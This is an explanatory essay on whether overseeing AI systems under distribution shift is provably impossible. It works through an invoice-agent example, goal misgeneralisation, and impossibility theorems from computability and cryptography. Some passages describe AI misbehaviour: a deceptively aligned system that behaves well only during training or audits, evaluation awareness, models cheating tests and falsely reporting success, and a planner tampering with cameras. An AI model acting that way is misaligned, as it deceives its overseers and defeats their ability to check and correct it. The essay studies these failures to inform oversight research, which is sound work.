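# Is there an impossibility result for overseeing AI systems under distribution shift?

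## What is oversight of an AI system, and what happens to it when conditions change?

Oversight of an AI system means checking its behaviour, by people or with the help of other AI systems, so that someone can prevent or correct bad behaviour. The overseer may be a person, such as an accountant who reads a sample of payments, or a second model that reads the first one's work. The overseer checks the system at a particular time and under particular conditions, but people rely on it later and often under different conditions. Reliable oversight despite that change may be mathematically impossible, or the obstacles may be cost, time and techniques that nobody has invented yet.

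### Training, testing and deployment

A modern AI system acquires its behaviour in training. Developers start with a model, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and a rule for scoring its outputs. A training algorithm changes the parameters until the outputs score well. The developers then stop adjusting the parameters and test the model on examples they held back from training. Deployment is ordinary use, in which the model receives inputs that its developers did not choose and its outputs have consequences.

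Oversight of an AI system takes different forms during training, testing and use. During training, people can provide the score the model learns from. They compare two answers, or two pieces of code, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. During testing, overseers set tasks, read the results and decide whether the system is fit for release. After release, they approve actions in advance, watch them as they happen or audit them afterwards. This is of little use unless someone can still stop or undo what went wrong.

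Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a system that can act through software tools as well as produce text, to process its invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the order and the delivery note, then pays it or holds it. An auditor checks a random sample of 300 of last quarter's payments and finds every one correct. If the agent got 1% of payments wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99 to the power 300 is roughly 0.049), so she has decent evidence that the error rate is lower. Her inference covers the invoices she sampled from, which all came from suppliers of physical goods. The next month the company starts using a new kind of supplier, one that rents out computing capacity, bills by usage and never issues a delivery note.

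The company can usually recover a mistaken payment, so this case is close to what researchers call a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions cannot do serious or irreversible harm. In many other uses of AI agents, mistakes do more harm or are harder to reverse.

### Four ways in which conditions change

Here, a distribution describes which inputs occur, how often, and which correct answers go with them. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs and situations developers used to train or test a system and those it encounters in use. Some shift happens all the time, as prices rise and staff leave, so knowing only that conditions changed explains little about a failure, and it helps to know what changed.

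In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to each input stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then tested on cartoons. It also describes a start-up developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. The firm had samples from patients but few from healthy men of the same age, so it used blood from university students instead. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet, but those differences would not have helped in a clinic.

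Statisticians have a standard repair for covariate shift. They give each old example the weight

$$\beta(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)},$$

the probability of the input $x$ under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones, and train again on the weighted data. Examples that resemble the new conditions then count for more. The repair needs every new input to have had some chance of occurring before. Where $p_{\text{old}}(x)$ is zero the weight is infinite, and no old example exists to carry it. The computing supplier is in that position if nothing like its invoices ever reached the agent.

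Concept shift is a change in the correct answer for the same input. If the company lowers the amount above which a manager must sign, the agent should hold an invoice in April that it would have been right to pay in March, even though the invoice looks the same. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which all cats become "dogs" overnight. Someone who saw only the pictures could not tell that anything had changed. To detect the change, the overseer needs information from outside the inputs, such as the memo about the new limit in the invoice case.

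The two kinds of shift have distinct definitions, but they are harder to tell apart when the inputs are truly new. A common measure of concept shift averages the gap between the old correct answer and the new one over the inputs met in use. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this average has no definite value when some of those inputs lie outside the old data. The old data do not determine an "old correct answer" for a kind of invoice that nobody had ever sent, so the formula can give any value. Their substitute pairs new inputs mainly with nearby old ones, using the way of moving one distribution onto the other that takes the least total movement, and compares the correct answers within each pair. People can estimate this measure from samples if they have correct answers for both old and new inputs. The auditor then has a more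 tractable problem. She can find the old supplier most like the new one and ask how far the right treatment of the two differs, though she still has to work out the right treatment of some of the new invoices first.

A system can also cause the shift itself. The textbook chapter gives the example of a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and sneakers with default. Once the lender acts on this, all the applicants start wearing Oxfords and the pattern disappears. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the mathematics of such cases, using $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. A test on data collected before deployment measures the model on the wrong distribution, because $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ does not exist until the model is in use. The same kind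 of shift occurs if suppliers discover that the agent never queries bills under 500 dollars and start splitting their bills.

Conditions can change without anyone gaming the system. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes a content recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can improve its score by predicting better, as its designers intend, or by changing the users whose clicks it predicts. Running a system for longer can also change its conditions. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent in a small grid world where it earned reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields that destroyed a monster on contact. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, a situation it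 had rarely seen in training, and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

The fourth kind is a shift that the system can recognise, and the clearest example is the end of testing. Test tasks may look artificial, a log file may record whether an audit is under way, or the date may fall after the announced end of a trial period. These signs are inputs, so a recognisable shift can also be a covariate shift. It differs from the other kinds because the signs carry information about oversight itself, so the system's behaviour can come to depend on whether anyone is checking (researchers call this evaluation awareness).

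### Failing to judge and failing to generalise

Two different things can go wrong for the auditor, and discussions of oversight often run them together.

Suppose the computing supplier bills for 80 hours of "architecture optimisation" and the agent pays. The auditor has the invoice, the contract and the payment record, but she cannot tell whether the payment was right. This is a failure to judge, which can happen without any distribution shift. A larger sample would only give her more payments she cannot assess. Suppose instead that she can reliably judge every invoice she sees, and all 300 payments in her sample were correct, but next month the agent starts paying the computing supplier twice. This is a failure to generalise, because the good behaviour she observed did not continue. Better judgement of the sample would not have helped, since it contained no errors.

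*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) is mostly about failures to judge. It examines the use of AI agents to do safety research, where many tasks have no clear criteria for success and human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval makes this worse because it removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves mostly those they miss. The paper also collects figures on models from earlier in 2026. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that people can still catch many such errors fairly easily, but they worry about harder work, where the same habits would be more difficult to see.

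They see two possible approaches. One is scalable oversight, which covers methods that help overseers judge work they couldn't judge unaided, for instance by splitting it into parts that are easier to check. The other is to train on tasks that people can judge and rely on the good behaviour carrying over to tasks they can't. The second approach avoids the need to judge the harder tasks, but the good behaviour may not generalise to them. This is one reason failures to judge and failures to generalise are easy to confuse.

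Real cases can be hard to classify. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have contained few harmful questions, so it learned to give informative answers even where nobody wanted them. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness during training, and they may have preferred answers of this kind. In that case the score was at fault, because it rewarded such answers. *AI Alignment*, a survey of the field by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), also treats such cases as hard to classify. An overseer who misidentifies the failure will probably try to fix the wrong thing.

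### Two routes from good behaviour to bad

Goal misgeneralisation is a more ordinary way for a system to fail to generalise. As Shah and colleagues define it, the system keeps the capabilities it would need for the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour there fits a different goal, one that also fitted its behaviour in training. "Goal" here describes behaviour and does not imply that the system wants anything. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives a clear example from CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses an obstacle course and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The reward was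 correct throughout, but "reach the coin" and "go right" had earned the same score in training, so the score could not distinguish between them.

The invoice agent could fail the same way. For suppliers of goods, "pay for what the company received" and "pay when the bill matches the attached document" lead to the same payments, because the attached document is a delivery note signed at the warehouse. But the computing firm attaches a usage report that it wrote itself, so an agent that had learned the second rule would pay every inflated bill promptly and with correct arithmetic. A breakdown on the new format would be easier to notice and would probably cost the company less.

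More varied training can help a great deal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often, but the researchers knew which feature to vary. Shah and colleagues stress that many features stay fixed throughout any training period without anyone thinking to list them. They give the example of a scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that keeps booking restaurants for a user who now wants video calls. Many of their demonstrations were deliberately constructed, so they show that goal misgeneralisation can happen but give little evidence of how often it does.

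A system could also behave well in training because doing so protects a different objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) calls this deceptive alignment and illustrates it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The trainers want the robot to reach corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. There are two training rounds, then three deployment rounds. If the robot goes to B during training, the training process permanently changes its objective to A. The robot therefore reaches B only once if it goes there in the first round, but three times if it goes to A in both training rounds and to B afterwards. A robot that knows these rules and plans across all five rounds will look obedient until training ends.

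The argument depends on three conditions:

- The system has an objective that extends beyond the next adjustment of its parameters.
- It can model the fact that training selects for a particular objective, and has some idea what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

The strategy makes sense under those conditions, but the example is only a calculation and leaves open how often real training would produce such a system. The possibility of such a system still changes how much an overseer can infer from the evidence. A misgeneralising agent may reveal its error as soon as a training level has the coin in an unusual place, but a deceptively aligned one would still go to the coin, because it has reason to behave well wherever it expects correction. In the invoice case, such an agent would pay correctly for as long as the log showed an active audit.

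### Longer tasks and thinner review

These distinctions matter more as agents work for longer between checks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The median uninterrupted stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That seems fair, but watching works only if the person recognises problems when they appear, and an agent in unfamiliar conditions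 may cause problems the person hasn't seen before.

In many companies, an AI system now does the overseeing instead of a person. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review. In the survey, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. Bowkis and colleagues warn that research agents' errors are more correlated when the agents share weights and training data. The same presumably holds for coding agents, so a change in conditions that misleads the agent writing the code may well mislead the agent reviewing it.

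## What would an impossibility result have to prove?

An impossibility result is a proof that no method meets a stated goal under stated assumptions. It covers even methods that nobody has thought of yet, which a list of failures can't do. For example, a coding agent that overlooks its own mistakes is a poor reviewer, but its failures don't show that good review is impossible. The proof applies only to the stated goal and assumptions, however, and a small change to either can reverse the result.

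### The parts of the claim

We can prove a small impossibility result about the auditor who found 300 correct payments. No rule based only on the record of past payments can always tell her whether an agent will pay the new computing supplier correctly. Two agents could both pay every supplier of goods correctly, while one would also pay the computing supplier correctly and the other would pay it twice. Their records so far would be identical, so a rule that looks only at the record must approve both agents or reject both, and either way it gets one wrong.

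If the rule passes both, it lacks soundness, the property that a check never passes a bad system. If it rejects both, it lacks completeness, the property that a check never rejects a good system. Either property is easy to get on its own, since an auditor can reject every system to be sound or pass every system to be complete. So a proof that no check is both sound and complete does not rule out a sound check that still passes most good systems, which may be all the company needs.

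The claim about the auditor depends on which agents are possible, what may change next month, what she can see, how much computing she can do and how sure she wants to be. If she knows that the vendor sells only a correct version and one with a bug that pays every bill twice, she can tell which one she has by checking a single goods invoice, so the claim is false. It is also false if next month's bills are all exact repeats of bills she has already checked, provided the agent always treats identical bills the same way.

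Her access matters too. With black-box access she sees only the system's inputs and outputs, but she may be able to choose the inputs. If she can send invented invoices to a copy of the agent, she can try one from a computing supplier and tell the two agents apart. A third agent might pay twice only on bills above 40,000 dollars that arrive on a Friday, and one trial invoice would probably not reveal this. With white-box access she also sees the internal parameters and computations. She could read the Friday rule in a short program, but a large neural network has billions of parameters, and she would have no general way to tell what rule they implement. From the training record she could learn, for instance, that no computing invoice appeared in training, so she would know where to test first.

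Extra computing power doesn't help an auditor who has only the old record, but it matters once she can run tests. If an invoice has 20 yes-or-no fields, there are about a million possible invoices ($2^{20}$), and at one per second she could try them all in 12 days. With 60 fields, trying them all would take more than 36 billion years. A proof that assumes the overseer has unlimited computing power must rest on some obstacle other than the length of that search.

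The last part is the guarantee she wants, which might be certainty, a small error rate or just something better than chance. Suppose that nine in ten agents with clean records on goods also handle computing bills correctly. If she approves every agent with a clean record, she will be right 90% of the time, but she cannot tell which ones will get the bills wrong. This does not give her a worst-case guarantee, which must hold for every system in the class, although it could still be very useful to a company whose bank can reverse a payment.

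### Every system, or any system worth building

Impossibility results about checking usually have the form

$$\forall M\ \exists A \in \mathcal{C}:\quad M \text{ misjudges } A,$$

which means that for every method $M$ there is some system $A$ in the class $\mathcal{C}$ that it gets wrong. People often want to draw a much stronger conclusion, that no overseer could have good grounds for trusting any system we would want to build. The formula doesn't support that. The awkward system can be a different one for each method, and it may be something nobody would ever want. A developer who chooses what to build needs only one useful system and a sound argument that it behaves well. (A correct verdict isn't enough, since the rule "always pass" is right about any good system by luck.)

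A recent theorem illustrates the gap. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper who may study a program's code for as long as necessary. The program is required never to perform a certain forbidden operation. Pérez-Acle proves that no finite rulebook whose approvals rest on machine-checkable evidence can approve every program that meets this requirement without also approving at least one that violates it. The proof is related to Rice's theorem, a classical result about what programs can determine about other programs.

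The outcome changes if only the first $T$ steps of each program matter, because the gatekeeper can always get the answer by running the program in a sandbox for $T$ steps. A checker that is never wrong must still take nearly that long on some programs. The outcome can also change if the gatekeeper may either allow or refuse harmless programs that nobody needs. It can then succeed if some checkable list contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. Pérez-Acle also tried random programs and describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical".

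Some writers draw the stronger conclusion. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that even where people can specify what an AI system should do, they generally cannot build or certify one that does it across open-ended conditions of use. Part of the case rests on worst-case theorems about verification, and Großmann accepts that these do not make every restricted system hard to verify. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no one can certify a "genuinely general system" safe "once and for all". Both quoted phrases are assumptions about the goal. Applying such a result to the systems companies sell requires the further premise that a useful system must be general enough for the hard cases to arise in it. That may be true, but it concerns what people need AI systems for, so a theorem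 about computation cannot establish it alone.

### Agreement between computers

Computer science has older impossibility results whose later history we can follow. One applies to a bank that keeps its records on several computers. The computers must either all record a transaction or all discard it, even if one of them crashes. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no protocol can guarantee that the computers will ever reach a decision.

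The theorem assumes that every message arrives intact but may take any length of time. The computers have no synchronised clocks, so they cannot use time-outs, and they cannot tell a dead computer from a slow one. They also follow fixed rules and make no random choices.

The proof has two steps. Each computer starts with a vote of 0 or 1, and the first step shows that at least one set of starting votes leaves both decisions possible. Suppose instead that the votes alone always settled the decision. Some sets must lead to 0 and others to 1, so if one set were changed into the other one vote at a time, at some point a single computer's vote would flip the decision. But if that computer sends nothing from the start, the others never receive its vote and must decide the same way in both cases. In the second step, Fischer and colleagues show that from any such undecided state, the network can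 deliver the oldest waiting message at a moment that leaves both decisions possible again. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every computer keeps working, every message arrives and no computer ever decides. The possibility of a crash is enough to allow this, because it prevents the computers from waiting to hear from everyone before they decide.

The same paper contains a protocol that works if more than half of the computers are working at the start and none fails along the way. Protocols for networks with known time limits already existed. Other researchers, including Michael Ben-Or, relaxed the goal by letting the computers toss coins and requiring only that they reach a decision with probability 1. Fischer and colleagues had anticipated this, writing that their results did not show the problem to be unsolvable in practice but pointed to a need for more realistic assumptions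 about timing and less strict requirements.

### Hiding how a program works

The second case, program obfuscation, took longer to resolve. An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand it. A company could use one to sell a program without revealing its method. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001) studied a natural definition of success, the "virtual black box", which requires that anything a person can efficiently work out from the rewritten code, they could also have worked out just by running the program on inputs of their choice.

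They proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for all programs. Their proof uses, roughly, a program that contains two long random passwords. If the input is the first password, the program returns the second. If the input is another program, it runs that program on the first password and reports whether the output is the second. Someone who has a working copy, however scrambled, can enter the copy's code as its own input and get a yes, which distinguishes it from an almost identical program that ignores the first password. Someone who can only submit inputs would have to guess the first password to notice the difference.

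A contrived counterexample can still tell us a good deal about ordinary cases. Barak and colleagues called theirs "somewhat contrived", but they also built encryption and signature schemes with the same defect and showed, under standard assumptions, that restricting the obfuscator to very simple circuits does not avoid it. When a proof about AI oversight relies on a strangely built system, it is likewise worth checking whether the proof still holds for a more restricted class of systems.

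Barak and colleagues also proposed weaker definitions that their proof did not rule out, including one that became known as indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires only that, if two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a given obfuscated copy came from. According to a survey by Jain, Lin and Sahai, cryptographers spent years trying to build it on new mathematical assumptions, many of which turned out to be false. In *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (2020), Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to construct it from four well-studied assumptions, which they later reduced to three. The 2001 theorem still holds, but the weaker tool serves many of the purposes for which people had wanted the stronger one.

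### Choosing what to prove

Readers of an impossibility proof about AI have to ask whether the result would still hold under a slightly different definition. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, raised this point in 2018 with Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of models on human preferences. In a post called *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano had offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his favoured approach to AI safety was doomed. In that approach, a form of scalable oversight, people judge work with the help of AI assistants and use the judgements to train the next, more capable assistant. Christiano already knew of many possible problems. He wanted arguments that worked through the natural fixes for a problem and showed that they systematically fail.

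Dai asked how anyone could establish that. Even if someone defined the problem formally and proved that it has no solution, how would they show that no other formal definition captures the same informal problem and does have a solution? Christiano agreed that there is a lot of freedom in choosing the definition, and said that a mathematical proof was therefore unlikely to be convincing "on its own", though it might help as part of a larger argument. He gave examples of posts that had changed his mind, none of which used heavy mathematics. Dai won half of the prize money for informal points about how hard it is to teach a system to accept correction when it learns from small pieces of a task.

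A partial answer to Dai is to prove that even a very weak goal is impossible. Fischer and colleagues required only that some computer eventually decide, and they assumed a perfectly reliable message system. Barak and colleagues required an obfuscator to hide just one yes-or-no fact about a program, and they set no limit on its running time. Ruling out such a weak goal leaves fewer neighbouring definitions under which a solution could exist, though in both cases some remained.

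In 2021, Christiano described how he works. He proposes a training method, tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces a system that deceives people and resists correction, and then looks for a method that would prevent that failure. In one example, people watch predicted videos of what would happen under various plans, and the AI system picks the plan whose video they would rate highest. This could fail if the system finds a plan for tampering with the cameras. Giving the raters AI assistants might help, but the system's model of the world may have come from a search too large to divide into pieces that the assistants could check. He then considers searching only among models that people can understand.

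In his first failure story for that idea, the system simulated the world atom by atom. The story was inconsistent because the simulation would have had to include the computer running it. A version with a less detailed simulation did not have this problem. Christiano put the chance of finding a method with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If every method fails, he hopes to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why the task is impossible, which he would also count as success.

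This is much less precise than a proof, since what counts as "plausible" is a matter of judgement and a person may fail to think of the right story. But it follows advice that Nancy Lynch, who proved the agreement theorem with two colleagues, has given to people who work on impossibility proofs. She recommends switching between trying to solve a problem and trying to prove it unsolvable whenever one gets stuck, because the reason an algorithm fails may apply to all algorithms, and the gap in a failed proof may suggest an algorithm. She reckoned her intuition about which way a result would go had been wrong about half the time.

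Lynch gave an example from her own work. She and two colleagues had proved a limit on reliable communication over a link that loses packets, using only a fixed set of packet labels. Their proof assumed a cap on how many packets a message needs in the best case, which looked like a technicality. While they were trying to remove that assumption, other researchers found a method that works without the cap. The method is impractical because it needs more packets for each successive message, but it shows that the theorem is false without the cap.

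### Impossible in principle, or out of reach

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys dozens of such results and sorts them by the mechanism that makes the task impossible. Deductive results limit what anyone can establish with perfect certainty, and Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that they rule out only 100% guarantees. In indistinguishability results, the data have lost the information needed, so more data of the same kind would not help. The auditor's two agents are indistinguishable in this way as long as she sees only goods invoices. Inductive results concern finite experience that fits many different rules, though further experience might narrow them down. Trade-off results show that some desirable properties, such as different standards of fairness, cannot all be achieved at once. Intractability results concern tasks that are possible in principle but impractical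 with limited time, memory and computing power.

The survey also marks how well each result is established. One entry is Yampolskiy's earlier claim that people cannot stay safely in control of an AI system more intelligent than they are. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that the proof works only in "degenerate conditions", where orders lead to self-referential paradoxes. They add that the same proof would show that nobody has perfect control over another person, or over themselves. People still have a fair amount of both kinds of control, so the proof must concern a stricter standard than the one that matters for safety.

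Remmelt Ellen, building on arguments by Forrest Landry, makes the broader claim that no method could keep a self-sufficient AI system, meaning one that maintains and replaces its own hardware, safe in the long run. To stay harmless, the system would have to detect the effects of its actions, compare them with its values and correct any drift. Ellen argues that it could track only a tiny part of its components' physical effects, and that small effects it missed could grow through feedback. Components whose side effects helped them last and multiply would also become more common. Because machines tolerate and need conditions that would kill people, the environment would gradually become unliveable for humans. Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years.

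The argument is right that control is always incomplete, but incomplete control can be sufficient. A thermostat doesn't measure most of what the air in a room does, yet it keeps the room warm. Ellen accepts that the question is whether the control available exceeds the control needed, but offers no measure of either. One critic replied that a well-designed system would foresee the drift and prevent it, for instance with error-correcting codes, and Ellen answered that this assumes the ability in dispute. Ellen also puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that such a system can be safe. That seems reasonable when people are deciding whether to build one, but a claim of impossibility needs its own proof, and the published case leaves out the formal reasoning.

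If no theorem rules out oversight, the remaining obstacles would be practical, but they could be very different. A method may exist but cost too much, as when the company could hire people to check every payment but would then save nothing by using the agent. Or nobody may have invented the method yet, which is roughly the position of an auditor who wants to read a payment rule out of a neural network. Or the method may exist but catch problems too late, as when the agent sends money within seconds and the audit takes place every quarter. Whether a late check is good enough depends on whether someone can undo the damage and try again.

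Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, has this last situation in mind. In 2022 he wrote that none of the difficulties he listed was impossible in principle. He thinks we could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. He compares this to a change in neural network design. Researchers spent decades passing signals through a complicated function that worked badly in networks with many layers before they found and adopted a very simple replacement, $\max(x, 0)$.

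Yudkowsky doubts that people will find the equivalent ideas for AI safety in time. Developers can train a system only in conditions where its mistakes are survivable, but they need its good behaviour to carry over to conditions where a mistake could kill everyone. He calls the first use in those conditions the "first critical try", since nobody would be left to learn from a failure. Competition between developers also limits the time available. He would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so pointing out that impossibility theorems rule out only perfect guarantees does not answer him. His most disputable premise is that there will be no useful retries. The invoice agent allows plenty of them, and a more dangerous system might also fail in small, recoverable ways first. Yudkowsky expects, however, that some of the worst problems will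 not appear until a system is already dangerous.

If he is right about the retries, a solution would not protect anyone who didn't have it when they needed it. A company that had to obfuscate a program in 2010 had no construction with well-founded security and could not have used the one published in 2020. A practical obstacle can therefore do as much harm as a fundamental one, but the two warrant different responses. Ellen concludes that nobody should ever come close to building such a system, while Yudkowsky's institute, in a 2026 statement quoted by Großmann, calls for a halt to AI development until the alignment problem "has been solved".

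## Does undecidability rule out reliable oversight?

Many impossibility arguments about AI oversight start from a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936, about whether computer programs ever finish.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever, for instance because they keep repeating a loop. The halting problem is to find one method that takes any program and any input and always predicts correctly which will happen. Suppose someone had written such a method as a program, $H$. A programmer could then write another program, $D$, that takes a program's code as input and works in two steps:

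1. It uses $H$ to predict whether that program would halt if it received its own code as input.
2. It does the opposite, looping forever if $H$ predicts halting and stopping if $H$ predicts looping.

When $D$ is given its own code, it loops if $H$ predicts that it will halt, and halts if $H$ predicts that it will loop. Either way $H$ is wrong, so no such $H$ can exist. A yes-or-no problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case correctly in finite time.

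Whether a program will cause harm is undecidable for the same reason. Suppose a checker could tell, for any payment program, whether it will ever steal the company's money. For any program $T$ and input $I$, we can write a payment program that ignores every invoice, runs $T$ on $I$ in isolation, and empties the company's account if $T$ ever finishes. This program steals the money if and only if $T$ halts on $I$, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this construction to prove that no program can decide, for all programs and inputs, whether running them will harm people.

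Rice's theorem, from 1953, generalises the point. It shows that every property of what a program computes is undecidable, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. It doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

These proofs don't involve distribution shift. The payment program above ignores its invoices, so it doesn't matter whether they come from a warehouse supplier or a computing firm. Even if the company always used the program under the same conditions, the vendor's checker would face the same problem. If undecidability ruled out reliable oversight, it would do so with or without distribution shift.

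### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca and colleagues apply the result to a superintelligence, a hypothetical system far more capable than the best human minds. They call it containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would harm people and lets it act otherwise, which requires a check that is both sound and complete. They also assume that the system can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and that its input can include any program. Under those assumptions, no algorithm can contain it.

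They accept that people make progress on undecidable problems by settling for approximate answers, which at best would have an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". That would be good enough for most purposes, but perhaps not for a system that could cause a catastrophe with a single error. They are more pessimistic about formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs. They argue that it works only for restricted classes of programs, while a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

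The flaw in this argument is that a program can be predictable even if its programming language can also express programs that nobody can predict. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. It adds that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is harder to do with today's agents, which write and run new code all the time. But a company can run this code with a time limit and no access to its bank account, so whether the code would ever halt doesn't affect whether it can move the company's money.

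Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the busy beaver problem, which is about very small Turing machines that start with a blank tape. One version is to find the largest number of steps that a machine with $n$ internal states can take before it halts. No algorithm can compute this for every $n$. In 2021 they reported that busy beavers were known only for $n$ below 5, and that about 40 five-state machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since proved that the five-state maximum is 47,176,870 steps. The proof decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts, and the proof-checking program Coq has verified it.

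The problem is still undecidable, because methods that cover larger and larger machines must become more complicated without limit. One known six-state machine runs for more than $10^{36{,}534}$ steps before it halts. But people can settle many particular cases of an undecidable problem, and an overseer always has a particular system to check.

### Systems that modify themselves

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, extends the argument to AI systems that rewrite their own code. It represents self-modification by a rule $\Phi$ that turns each program into its next version. For a certain class of such rules, Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether an update preserves its status as safe or unsafe. From this, Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can tell whether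 a system already known to be safe will remain so after its next update, and that lasting certification is possible only once a system's behaviour has stopped changing.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program is "safe" if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes every answer except the one for input 0. Every program is unsafe after this update, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now can easily predict that it will become unsafe. The theorem holds in this example only because nobody can always tell whether a program was safe before the update, but the conclusion assumes that this is already known.

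Other update rules do support the conclusion. Suppose a harmless program only prints the code of some program $T$, and an update makes it run $T$ and then empty the company's account. The new version is safe only if $T$ never halts, so no algorithm can predict the outcome for every harmless program of this kind. But a company doesn't have to allow such updates. It could let an agent keep changing how it reads invoices while a fixed piece of code limits each payment to the amount on a signed order. The limit would still hold as the agent's behaviour changed. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the system to a fixed set of permitted changes can avoid the theorem, but with some loss of capacity for self-improvement. The claim that only "narrow" systems can be certified therefore depends on defining a general system as one that may modify itself without restriction.

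The paper also argues that a second AI system can't solve the problem by overseeing the first. If the overseer is as capable as the system it checks, it needs its own overseer, and so on without end. If it is weaker, it can check only finitely many inputs, and the system may misbehave on the others. The claim about weaker overseers depends on defining them as seeing only the system's behaviour, never its code. A proof about code can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For example, a one-line proof shows that a program that always returns 0 will never return 1.

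Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, so a small, fixed program can check proofs that a far more capable system has produced. Gumbau Mezquita discusses one such scheme, proof-carrying code, in which the AI system has to supply a proof of safety before it acts, and objects that the system couldn't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. A company might gladly accept that loss of completeness.

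### Finite systems and exponential searches

Rice's theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A deployed model has limited numerical precision and input length, so it has finitely many possible inputs, though far too many to test. A model that reads up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about $10^{5000}$ possible inputs.

Gumbau Mezquita grants that checking one fixed finite system is decidable, but objects that certifying safety across all possible finite hardware configurations is undecidable. This is true, but a company only needs a certificate for the system it uses, and a new one whenever it changes that system. The serious problem with finite systems is how much computation the checking takes.

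Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) is NP-complete. This means that a solution is easy to check once found, but nobody knows a search method that is always fast. A ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. If an overseer knew which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to a set of linear equations, and a standard algorithm could quickly check whether any input breaks a given rule. But $n$ units have up to $2^n$ combinations of cases.

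The researchers nevertheless proved several properties of networks from a real application, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their algorithm lets units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it looks for a solution, repairs them as it goes, and splits a unit into its two cases only when repairs don't work. They tried it on 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs and therefore up to about $2 \times 10^{90}$ combinations of cases. They proved, for example, that the system never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course.

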